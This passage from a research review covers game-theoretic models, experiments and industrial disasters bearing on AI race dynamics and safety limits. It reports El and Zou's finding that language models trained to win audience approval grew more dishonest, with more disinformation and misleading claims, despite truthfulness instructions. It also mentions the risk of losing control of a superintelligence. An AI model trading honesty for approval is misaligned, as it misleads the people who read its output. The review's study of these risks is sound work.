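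This is a coordination game. Every case in the suicide region is also a coordination game, because deploying alone has negative value there. A larger disaster therefore also widens the range of cases in which two players who trusted each other would hold back.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, reach a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country on the baseline path has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from the added danger.

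If its rival stays on the baseline path, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when c exceeds the gain. When c is smaller, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 24, so restraint is stable at c = 40 but not at c = 10.

If the rival accelerates, however, the country loses c whether or not it accelerates too. As in Tan's analysis, c cancels out of the comparison, so accelerating is better by 24 even if c is 1,000. In the RAND model, a bigger catastrophe can therefore make restraint stable, but mutual racing remains stable too.

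A larger disaster reduces the trust that restraint requires. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Accelerating always gains 24, and it adds a loss of c only if the rival holds back, so restraint is better when p is above 24/c. At c = 40 a country must be more than 60% sure that its rival will hold back, while at c = 240 anything above 10% is enough. The size of the disaster therefore matters a good deal unless the rival is certain to race.

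Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is the default. That is a claim about how rivals behave, which can't be settled by mathematics. The RAND model also assumes that both countries agree on the danger. If one put c at 10 and the other at 40, the first would accelerate whatever its rival did, and the second, knowing this, would follow. The model further assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If joining the race instead raised a country's expected loss by more than 24, that country would hold back even if its rival were racing.

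Abraham and colleagues also extend the game over many rounds, with a fixed chance of AGI arriving in each and smaller returns until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. In the prisoner's dilemma above (c = 10), a country would need to gain about 1.6 more per round from caution than from accelerating if AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 14 more if the chance were 50%. In another version, each country holds back until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. Restraint can last in this version if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries gain more before it arrives from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration. Developers who think AGI is near are therefore harder to hold to a limit, even if its dangers are the same.

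### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each see the other hold back and then respond, which neither side can do in Tan's comparison or the single-round RAND game. The firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A disaster ends all profits for both. Its hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology advances. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

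If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends by a definite point. Once firm A has stopped, only firm B's progress could cause disaster. B can no longer assume that disaster would come anyway, so it must weigh that risk when deciding whether to continue. B stops once the hazard rate exceeds the rate at which further progress would raise its profits. A can foresee this, so it is willing to stop first. A higher hazard rate therefore ends the race sooner, the opposite of what Tan finds.

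This reasoning is weaker if B is slow to learn that A has stopped, because in the meantime A falls behind and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make cooperation harder before it makes it easier, if each firm fears that the other may be irrational and never stop. In their example, each firm thinks its rival is only about 8% likely to be rational. With slow news, both may stop on the same date, because each would lose too much by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. With somewhat faster news, each loses little by waiting, so both wait and neither stops. With very fast news, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow. Partial monitoring could therefore be worse than very little monitoring.

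### Racing and pacing

In 2026, several leaders of AI developers called for pacing, which means letting AI capability grow only as fast as safety work advances. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would do this for profit alone, without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety work can handle, rises at a speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either firm goes above it, the hazard rate is positive and may grow with the distance above the threshold.

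A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's lowers them at rate β. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both pace along the threshold, they grow at g(α − β) with no danger. A stream of profits that starts at 1, grows at rate k and is discounted at rate r is worth 1/(r − k), and a constant hazard rate h acts like extra discounting. Starting together on the threshold, each firm gets:

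- from pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- from racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + h)

Here h is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth what it is actually worth, given that the danger may grow as the race goes on. Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger, which gives

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, the right-hand side is 2% a year. Profits grow by 4% a year under racing and 2% under pacing, so the danger has to matter to the firms at least as much as the 2 percentage points of annual growth they give up by pacing.

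This condition compares what the firms get if both pace with what they get if both race. In the model it also marks where pacing becomes a possible equilibrium, but it does not mark where racing stops being one. A leader whose rival will race regardless gives up more by slowing down, because it loses its own growth without any matching slowdown by the rival. Racing remains an equilibrium until h exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, that is 5% a year:

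| Effective hazard per year | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| 2% to 5% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 5% | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

In the middle range, firms may race even though both would earn more by pacing. Faster safety work makes pacing more attractive, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rises to 0.75, the boundaries fall to 1% and 2.5%.

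Below the lower boundary, both firms earn more by racing, but the public may not be better off. A steady hazard of 1.5% a year gives about a 14% chance of disaster within ten years, and the model counts only the profits the firms would lose. Coordination would not help the public here, because the firms would gain nothing from it.

Even when the danger is high, firms that start too far above the threshold may keep racing, because a pause would leave them in danger until safety work caught up and they would lose growth meanwhile. With r = 8% and a steady hazard of 3%, the formulas imply that two evenly matched firms would pause if safety work could catch up within about three and a half years, and would keep racing if it needed longer.

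Each firm keeps pacing because it expects that speeding up would make its rival speed up too. One strategy that works in the middle range is to pace as long as the other firm does, and race forever after any departure. A competitor clause in a safety framework has the same structure, so it can support restraint as well as give developers an excuse to abandon it. To support restraint, it requires that developers can tell whether a rival has really crossed the line.

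### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers often have more capable models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. They assume that only deployed models earn profits, create danger or become visible to the rival. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing therefore gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

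A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, and the longest lag at which pacing still holds depends on the danger. With the same numbers as before (r = 8%, α = 0.10, β = 0.06 and g = 0.5), the formulas give a limit of just over six years if the hazard is 3% a year, but only about 14 months if it is 2.2%. Below 2%, pacing fails however short the lag, and from 5% upwards it holds at any lag. Hidden progress does most harm when the danger is only just large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

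Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, races often became more dangerous when teams knew more about each other's capabilities. Each team chose its level of safety only once, so it could use this information to decide how much risk to take but could not respond to a rival's later moves.

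### Which assumptions matter most

The models differ most in what they assume about the rival's move. If the rival will deploy whatever a developer does, the developer's restraint doesn't change the risk of the rival causing a disaster, so that risk cannot deter the developer from deploying. The size of the disaster matters again if the rival might respond to restraint.

Firms may also hold back at a lower hazard if they can reverse a pause. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, firms that can only stop permanently keep racing until the hazard reaches 10% a year, even if they see each other's stops immediately. If one stops sooner, the other continues, and the first can't punish it by restarting. Firms that can pause and resume may hold back once the hazard reaches 2% if safety work advances at half their top speed, or about 4% if it hardly advances. A company can usually restart training after a pause,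 so the reversible case seems closer to AI development, though published model weights can't be recalled.

Visibility helps if a firm can respond in time. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would calm a race while both sides were far from AGI, but predicts a sprint near the end, when the side that is behind learns that its rival is about to win and deploys an unsafe system first. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never face this situation, because profits change smoothly and there is no final prize. The argument that rivals will restrain themselves is therefore weakest if AGI brings a sudden, decisive victory.

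### The case for racing and its premises

That victory is what advocates of a national race expect. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept their premises for the sake of argument. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these premises also make racing extremely dangerous:

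- **War.** A rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy would have reason to attack the project before it finished. If the rival could steal the research instead, it might not need to attack, but the leader would lose its lead.
- **Loss of control.** An AI able to defeat every army would be an equally great threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage also probably requires a very sudden leap in ability, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
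- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled such a system would dominate their own country as well as foreign ones, so a democracy might win the race and cease to be a democracy.

On this view the race is a coordination game, and mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing that verification would not have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman also expect that the huge data centres needed for a project would be hard to hide, though they note that more efficient or widely distributed training could change that.

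The argument applies less well to companies. A state fears an attack on its territory and the loss of its constitution. An executive may worry about both, but could also be one of the few people who would hold the concentrated power. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but gradual advantage could also reject the argument, since both the prize and the three dangers would then be smaller.

Katzke and Futerman themselves set out the strongest case for racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. Suppose it also regards a Chinese superintelligence as just as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China controls the system. Building is then the safer choice for the United States, even though it risks human extinction. The reasoning is valid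 as long as American restraint cannot lower the 20%. If an agreement that both sides could verify brought it below 10%, the same concern for survival would favour holding back.

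## Experiments and simulations of a race

Real people may not pursue their payoffs as consistently as the players in most of these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of strangers play a simplified version of the race Han and colleagues had modelled.

### A race between strangers

Each participant played a company competing with one rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choices and positions. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

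In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe development increased a player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. A player who always chose Unsafe ran the maximum risk, and one who chose it a third of the time ran a third of that risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

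Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and each player makes the same choice throughout. A player can then expect these totals:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5 |
| **Always Unsafe, 10% maximum risk** | 109 | 61 |
| **Always Unsafe, 60% maximum risk** | 49 | 27 |
| **Always Unsafe, 90% maximum risk** | 12 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. Two Unsafe players even earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so participants in that group had no good financial reason to be cautious. At 60% and 90%, the race is a coordination game. A player at 60% should choose Safe only if it is more than 68% sure that its rival will too, while at 90% a 3% chance is enough.

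Players who reasoned this way would have been far more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. But among the 338 people in the main analysis, the average share of Unsafe choices after the first round was 56% at both levels, compared with 64% at a maximum risk of 10%.

Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting the data. They expected safer play at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results did not match their model, and that group played Unsafe significantly more often than the other two.

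Unsafe play may be so common partly because mutual safety is less stable than it looks in the table. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe in the other eight rounds finishes half a step ahead, runs only a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Domingos and Han find that once players can react to each other, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90%, players can deter a single Unsafe move by copying what the other did last. If the rival answers the Unsafe move with one of its own, the race ends in a tie and the first player can expect only 54 points. A small breach therefore helps a player only if the rival doesn't notice it or doesn't respond.

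### Following a rival, and falling behind

Domingos and Han's predictions were not confirmed, so they looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. The odds of an Unsafe choice were then about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607), so a player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe would become about 65% likely to do so. When both players had just played Safe, each further step a player was behind also raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third.

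Both patterns come from a search that began after the planned tests had failed, and the evidence for one is stronger than for the other. The response to a rival's move appears throughout the main analysis, but in the type of analysis that Domingos and Han had registered in advance, it shrinks to about 1.3 times the odds and narrowly misses statistical significance. That analysis allows for lasting differences between pairs, so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

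The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less robust. It is just significant (p = 0.048) if the analysis accounts for each player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) if it doesn't. The effect also disappears when the player's own last move was Unsafe. But players who are behind have usually played Safe more often than their rivals, so they are probably more cautious, which should make the effect harder to detect.

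The most useful result for real companies is probably that, contrary to the prediction, increasing the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, while a rival's behaviour apparently did. If developers react the same way, evidence that a competitor has slowed may slow them more than better evidence of danger. But executives have advisers, months to decide and far more than £2 at stake, and any of these could make them more or less careful.

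The setback also fell only on the player who took the risk, and only if that player won or tied. At 90%, a player can therefore earn more points by losing. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, someone who plays Safe once and then Unsafe finishes just behind, avoids any setback and earns about 17 points, while the winner can expect about 12. A developer could not escape a global catastrophe by coming second. The players also hadn't promised to play Safe, so the experiment can't show whether a public commitment would have held them back.

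Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. That would require a comparison group that didn't compete. In 2023, Huber and colleagues pooled 45 experimental designs by many research teams to test whether competition makes people behave less morally. They found a small harmful effect on average, but it varied widely between designs, which suggests that the details of the situation matter a great deal. The tasks were also brief and the stakes low, so the result is little evidence of how a company would behave if it could lose its whole market.

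### When a group loses together

In another set of experiments, which comes closer to a shared catastrophe, each member of a group can give up some private gain to prevent a disaster that would hit them all. Researchers designed these experiments with climate change in mind, but the choice is more general.

Milinski and colleagues ran the original version in 2008. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, six people received €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not paid in. If it didn't, they lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90% only about half reached it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that a higher risk raised contributions,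 but most groups fell short by a small margin, so they paid most of the money needed and still risked losing the rest.

Some of these failures were reasonable. A player who paid a fair share of the target, €20, had €20 left. If nobody paid, each player could expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Failing left everyone much worse off only at the 90% risk, so the worrying cases are the half of the groups that failed there.

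Communication can largely solve this problem if everyone knows where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding.

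If nine students buy 15 chips each, the tenth student's purchase decides the outcome. Buying 15 chips costs that student €6 and prevents a loss of €15, so the game is one of coordination. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss, including all ten that knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. About 98% of the students in these 20 groups bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than pledged.

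### Why an uncertain threshold undoes cooperation

Barrett and Dannenberg gave another 20 groups the same choices but told them only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. A spinning wheel picked the number after the groups had bought their chips. All 20 groups suffered the loss. They bought fewer than 80 chips on average, below even the lowest possible threshold.

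Individual incentives explain most of the collapse. Buying 200 chips would have made the group completely safe and left each student €14 better off than if nobody had bought any. But once a group has 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 return, an expensive chip brings its buyer €0.20 but costs €1. The same chip brings the ten students €2 in total, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

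Uncertainty also changed how students used their pledges. Those who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets for the group and pledged slightly more on average, but about four in five bought fewer chips than they had pledged. In the follow-up questions, students said their proposals were meant to motivate others to contribute. A company might similarly sign an ambitious safety commitment in the hope that its rivals will honour it.

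The result matters for safety limits because a developer that sets a capability threshold is guessing where serious danger begins. If everyone knew that the next model would cause a disaster, each developer would have a strong selfish reason not to build it. That reason is much weaker if the danger could begin anywhere over the next several generations of models, since each new one adds only some risk. Writing a precise number into a safety framework doesn't solve this problem, because developers still don't know where the danger begins.

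How much uncertainty can cooperation survive? Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, expected a sharp dividing line. Under their rules, an expensive chip is worth more than its €1 price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide. They tested several ranges, with results that Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, summarise:

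| Possible thresholds | Value of one expensive chip to its buyer, within the range | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Decides the outcome if the group is one chip short | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Cooperation collapsed where the arithmetic predicted, although even on the favourable side of the line most groups failed.

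Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning could rescue a group that had started out uncertain. Six players with $40 each made payments over ten rounds, and they would lose 90% of their remaining money if the total fell below a threshold. Some groups knew that it was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers counted how many had paid at least $120:

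| What the group knew | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 throughout | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 4 of 10 |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups of each kind, the difference between seven successes and three could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, though this would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120.

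Tests of dangerous abilities could give AI developers this kind of warning, but these experiments suggest that the tests would have to locate the danger quite precisely to change what self-interested developers do. A vague warning may still be better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

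The games differ from AI development in ways that could make cooperation among developers either harder or easier. The players were equals, and each knew what a disaster would cost and that it would certainly happen if the group fell short. Developers disagree about all of this, which should make cooperation harder. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they have years to negotiate, monitor each other and respond. The games also had no winner. A player who held back lost some money but didn't hand a rival the market, so the games test how people respond to a shared danger but not to a race.

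### War games with states and companies

War games can combine a race with a shared danger, but they allow much less control. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise, two teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, teams choose policies and divide their research effort, partly in secret. The most advanced systems in the game could transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll usually determines whether such a system is safe.

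*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games simulating an AI race, played between 2020 and 2024. No team delayed deploying the AI systems they were racing to build because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it in their own research. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one of them usually broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

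Ignorance of the risks doesn't explain this. In at least ten games, most of the players already worked in AI development or governance, and four games were with groups from AI companies. Players who played companies were generally less careful than those who played either government.

Teams that paused before reaching the most advanced systems often avoided a catastrophe, and almost every game had at least one team that argued for safety. Players were sometimes willing to stop early, but never at the last moment, when they were close to winning. Tan's model predicts roughly this behavior at the end of a race. The pattern also suggests that a safety limit may be easier to keep if it comes well before a developer expects to win.

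Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Three of the four researchers designed the game, ran it, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote up their impressions. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also deliberately designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

The schedule probably matters too, because a team that delays on the final turn has no later turn to benefit from, whereas a real company that delays a release can still sell the product next year. The players also had no jobs, fortunes or lives at stake. "Never in 43 games" is therefore not an estimate of how often real companies would stop. The games are more useful for showing how a race might go wrong, for example through secret research after a public agreement, or an attack by the losing side.

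### Language models as players

Language models are cheaper than people and can play the same race many times. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the race that Domingos and Han, who both took part in the new study, had designed for people. They compared the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
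| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The players behaved very differently in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which was much closer to the best strategy given the payoffs than anything the human participants did. People varied far more from one to another than most of the models did, and the best predictor of a person's next choice was the rival's last move. Even GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was almost the same as the human one, showed little sign of responding to its rival. A model that matches people's average behavior may therefore be a poor guide to how people would react to a new rule or a rival's breach.

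A model may also misunderstand the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. When they gave it a summary of what each choice would bring in the current round, it chose Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%, though that difference could be chance. They didn't test the seven models this way, and those models may well understand the game much better.

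The prompt's wording had a stronger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive in charge was cautious and others that the executive was a risk-taker. The share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest description than under the most cautious one, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk, by contrast, was almost unrelated to how they played. A researcher who uses language models to simulate companies could therefore get nearly any level of recklessness by changing a sentence in the prompt.

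The study also weakly tests whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a rival.

These simulations provide little evidence about how today's executives would behave. They would become more relevant if companies let AI agents make decisions about research or releases, because an agent's caution might depend heavily on the wording of its instructions.

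### Training models to win an audience

In all the games above, somebody chooses whether to take a risk, but competition can also make a product worse without anyone making that choice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers, played by another language model, picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions and, in some runs, also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

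In the best case, the trained model's posts won about 58% of contests against the original model's. Real people also chose the trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Dishonest or harmful content usually increased as well, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou measured five kinds of such content in each of two models, Qwen and Llama, and nine of the ten results went up. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation increased by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Most of the other changes were much smaller. In Llama's sales pitches, for example, misleading claims rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The one decrease was in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%.

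The models in this experiment were far less capable than current frontier models, and misleading advertisements are far less harmful than a catastrophe. But a company that repeatedly trains its models on whatever customers prefer could gradually make them less honest without anyone deciding to break a rule. A safety limit that applies only to deliberate decisions, such as whether to release a model, would miss this decline unless the company also tested for it.

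El and Zou present their result as a consequence of market competition, but their training method doesn't require a rival company. Each model learned from contests between two of its own messages. A monopolist that trained a model purely to increase sales could get the same result, so greed could explain it at least as well as fear of a competitor.

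## Evidence from other industries

Inquiries into disasters can trace how a real organisation gets used to a danger over years, a process no experiment can reproduce. Investigators can question the people involved and read what engineers wrote at the time. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Deepwater Horizon oil blowout are all unusually well documented.

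### Challenger and the O-ring limit

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the fault to 1977, when the contractor, Morton Thiokol, found in a test that pressure opened the joint instead of closing it. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design, warning in one memo of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol thought the problem was minor, and the basic design stayed the same.

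The designers had expected that hot gas would never touch the rings, so the original limit on damage was zero. It didn't stay there:

| Date | What happened | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | The next top-level flight review did not mention it |
| December 1982 | Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup | NASA waived its rule requiring a backup, days before the next launch |
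| February 1984 | Gas damaged two rings on one flight | They accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | Gas got past several rings on the coldest launch yet, at 53°F (12°C) | Thiokol called this "not desirable" but "acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup eroded too | Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

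The limit adopted in 1984 left a margin of about 5%, and the damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the limit. Managers blamed the April failure on a leak test run at too low a pressure. They raised the pressure, although they knew that higher pressure blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe return became a reason to lower the standard slightly more.

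The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended not flying below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. A Marshall manager said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launching, and Challenger flew with the joint at about 31°F. Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove the rocket would fail and couldn't.

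Existing data could have made a stronger case against launching Challenger, but nobody had compared cold flights with warm ones. All four shuttle flights at 63°F or below had suffered O-ring damage, but only three of the twenty at 66°F or above had. How well a safety limit works therefore depends heavily on whether people have to prove danger or safety. If a developer stops only when somebody proves that a model is dangerous, poor evidence makes it more likely to go ahead.

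### Greed, schedule or habit at NASA

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. NASA was also in a hurry. It had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that revenue from frequent flights would cover much of the cost. The commission reported that in 1985 NASA projected 24 flights a year by 1990, though nine had already strained the system.

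In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if the company didn't fix the seal quickly. Here competition gave Thiokol a reason to do more safety work, because NASA could see the fault.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first suspected that "amoral, calculating managers" were behind the Challenger disaster, as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after working through the archives, and concluded in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". She attributed it to the normalization of deviance, the process by which an organisation comes to treat repeated departures from its own rules as acceptable.

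In Vaughan's account, engineers first treated each new kind of damage as a heightened risk. They analysed it, found a local cause and reclassified it as normal. If the next incident was only slightly worse than the last, it seemed acceptable too. Most flights had no such damage, which made the incidents look unconnected. Following every procedure also reassured people that their conclusions were sound.

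Senior officials could have stopped this, but they depended on what the engineering group told them. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that mentioned the effect of cold shrank to a single chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the chart left out temperature. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that the way an organisation divides its work hides information even if nobody intends to hide it. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion the day before the launch.

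Schedule pressure still matters in Vaughan's account. She argues that worry about cost and delay kept the engineers from halting flights for the long tests they needed, and that the pressure shaped what seemed reasonable before anyone weighed the options. She rejects the view that managers knowingly traded lives for the schedule. Her claim that they followed NASA's rules is harder to accept in full, because the Rogers Commission found that this launch constraint never went to a higher level of management, though NASA required it.

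Habit probably best explains the years from 1981 to 1985, but pressure from the customer better explains the final night, when engineers were openly objecting. There is little sign of greed in the sense of someone expecting a disaster and taking the money anyway. NASA's limit also moved without a race against a rival for a decisive prize. AI developers could loosen their limits in the same way without noticing. A company that releases several models close to a capability threshold and sees no disaster may conclude that the threshold was too cautious, even though it would probably see the same results if each release carried a 5% risk of disaster.

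Vaughan points out that punishment deters only people who think they are doing something wrong. She cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two. After a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up in 2003, Vaughan concluded that largely the same organisational causes had produced both disasters, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

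### The 737 MAX and the cost of training

The Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer case of pressure from a competitor. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. The following July American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, placed a large order for Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but then chose the faster option of putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

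Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the role of MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

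Competition affected the aircraft in several ways:

- **Training.** Airlines save money if pilots who already fly one model can move to the next without time in a simulator. Boeing made this a design goal and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training after all.
- **Design.** The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. It later made the software much more powerful at low speeds but still let a single sensor trigger it. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within about four seconds, though one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.
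- **Disclosure.** Boeing employees discussed in 2013 how describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. In 2016 Boeing obtained permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

The House committee also found that MCAS failed to meet Boeing's own design requirements, so the case closely resembles an AI developer exceeding its own safety limits. Boeing kept information from the regulator and the pilots who might have objected, whereas NASA's engineers had argued about the O-rings in writing for years.

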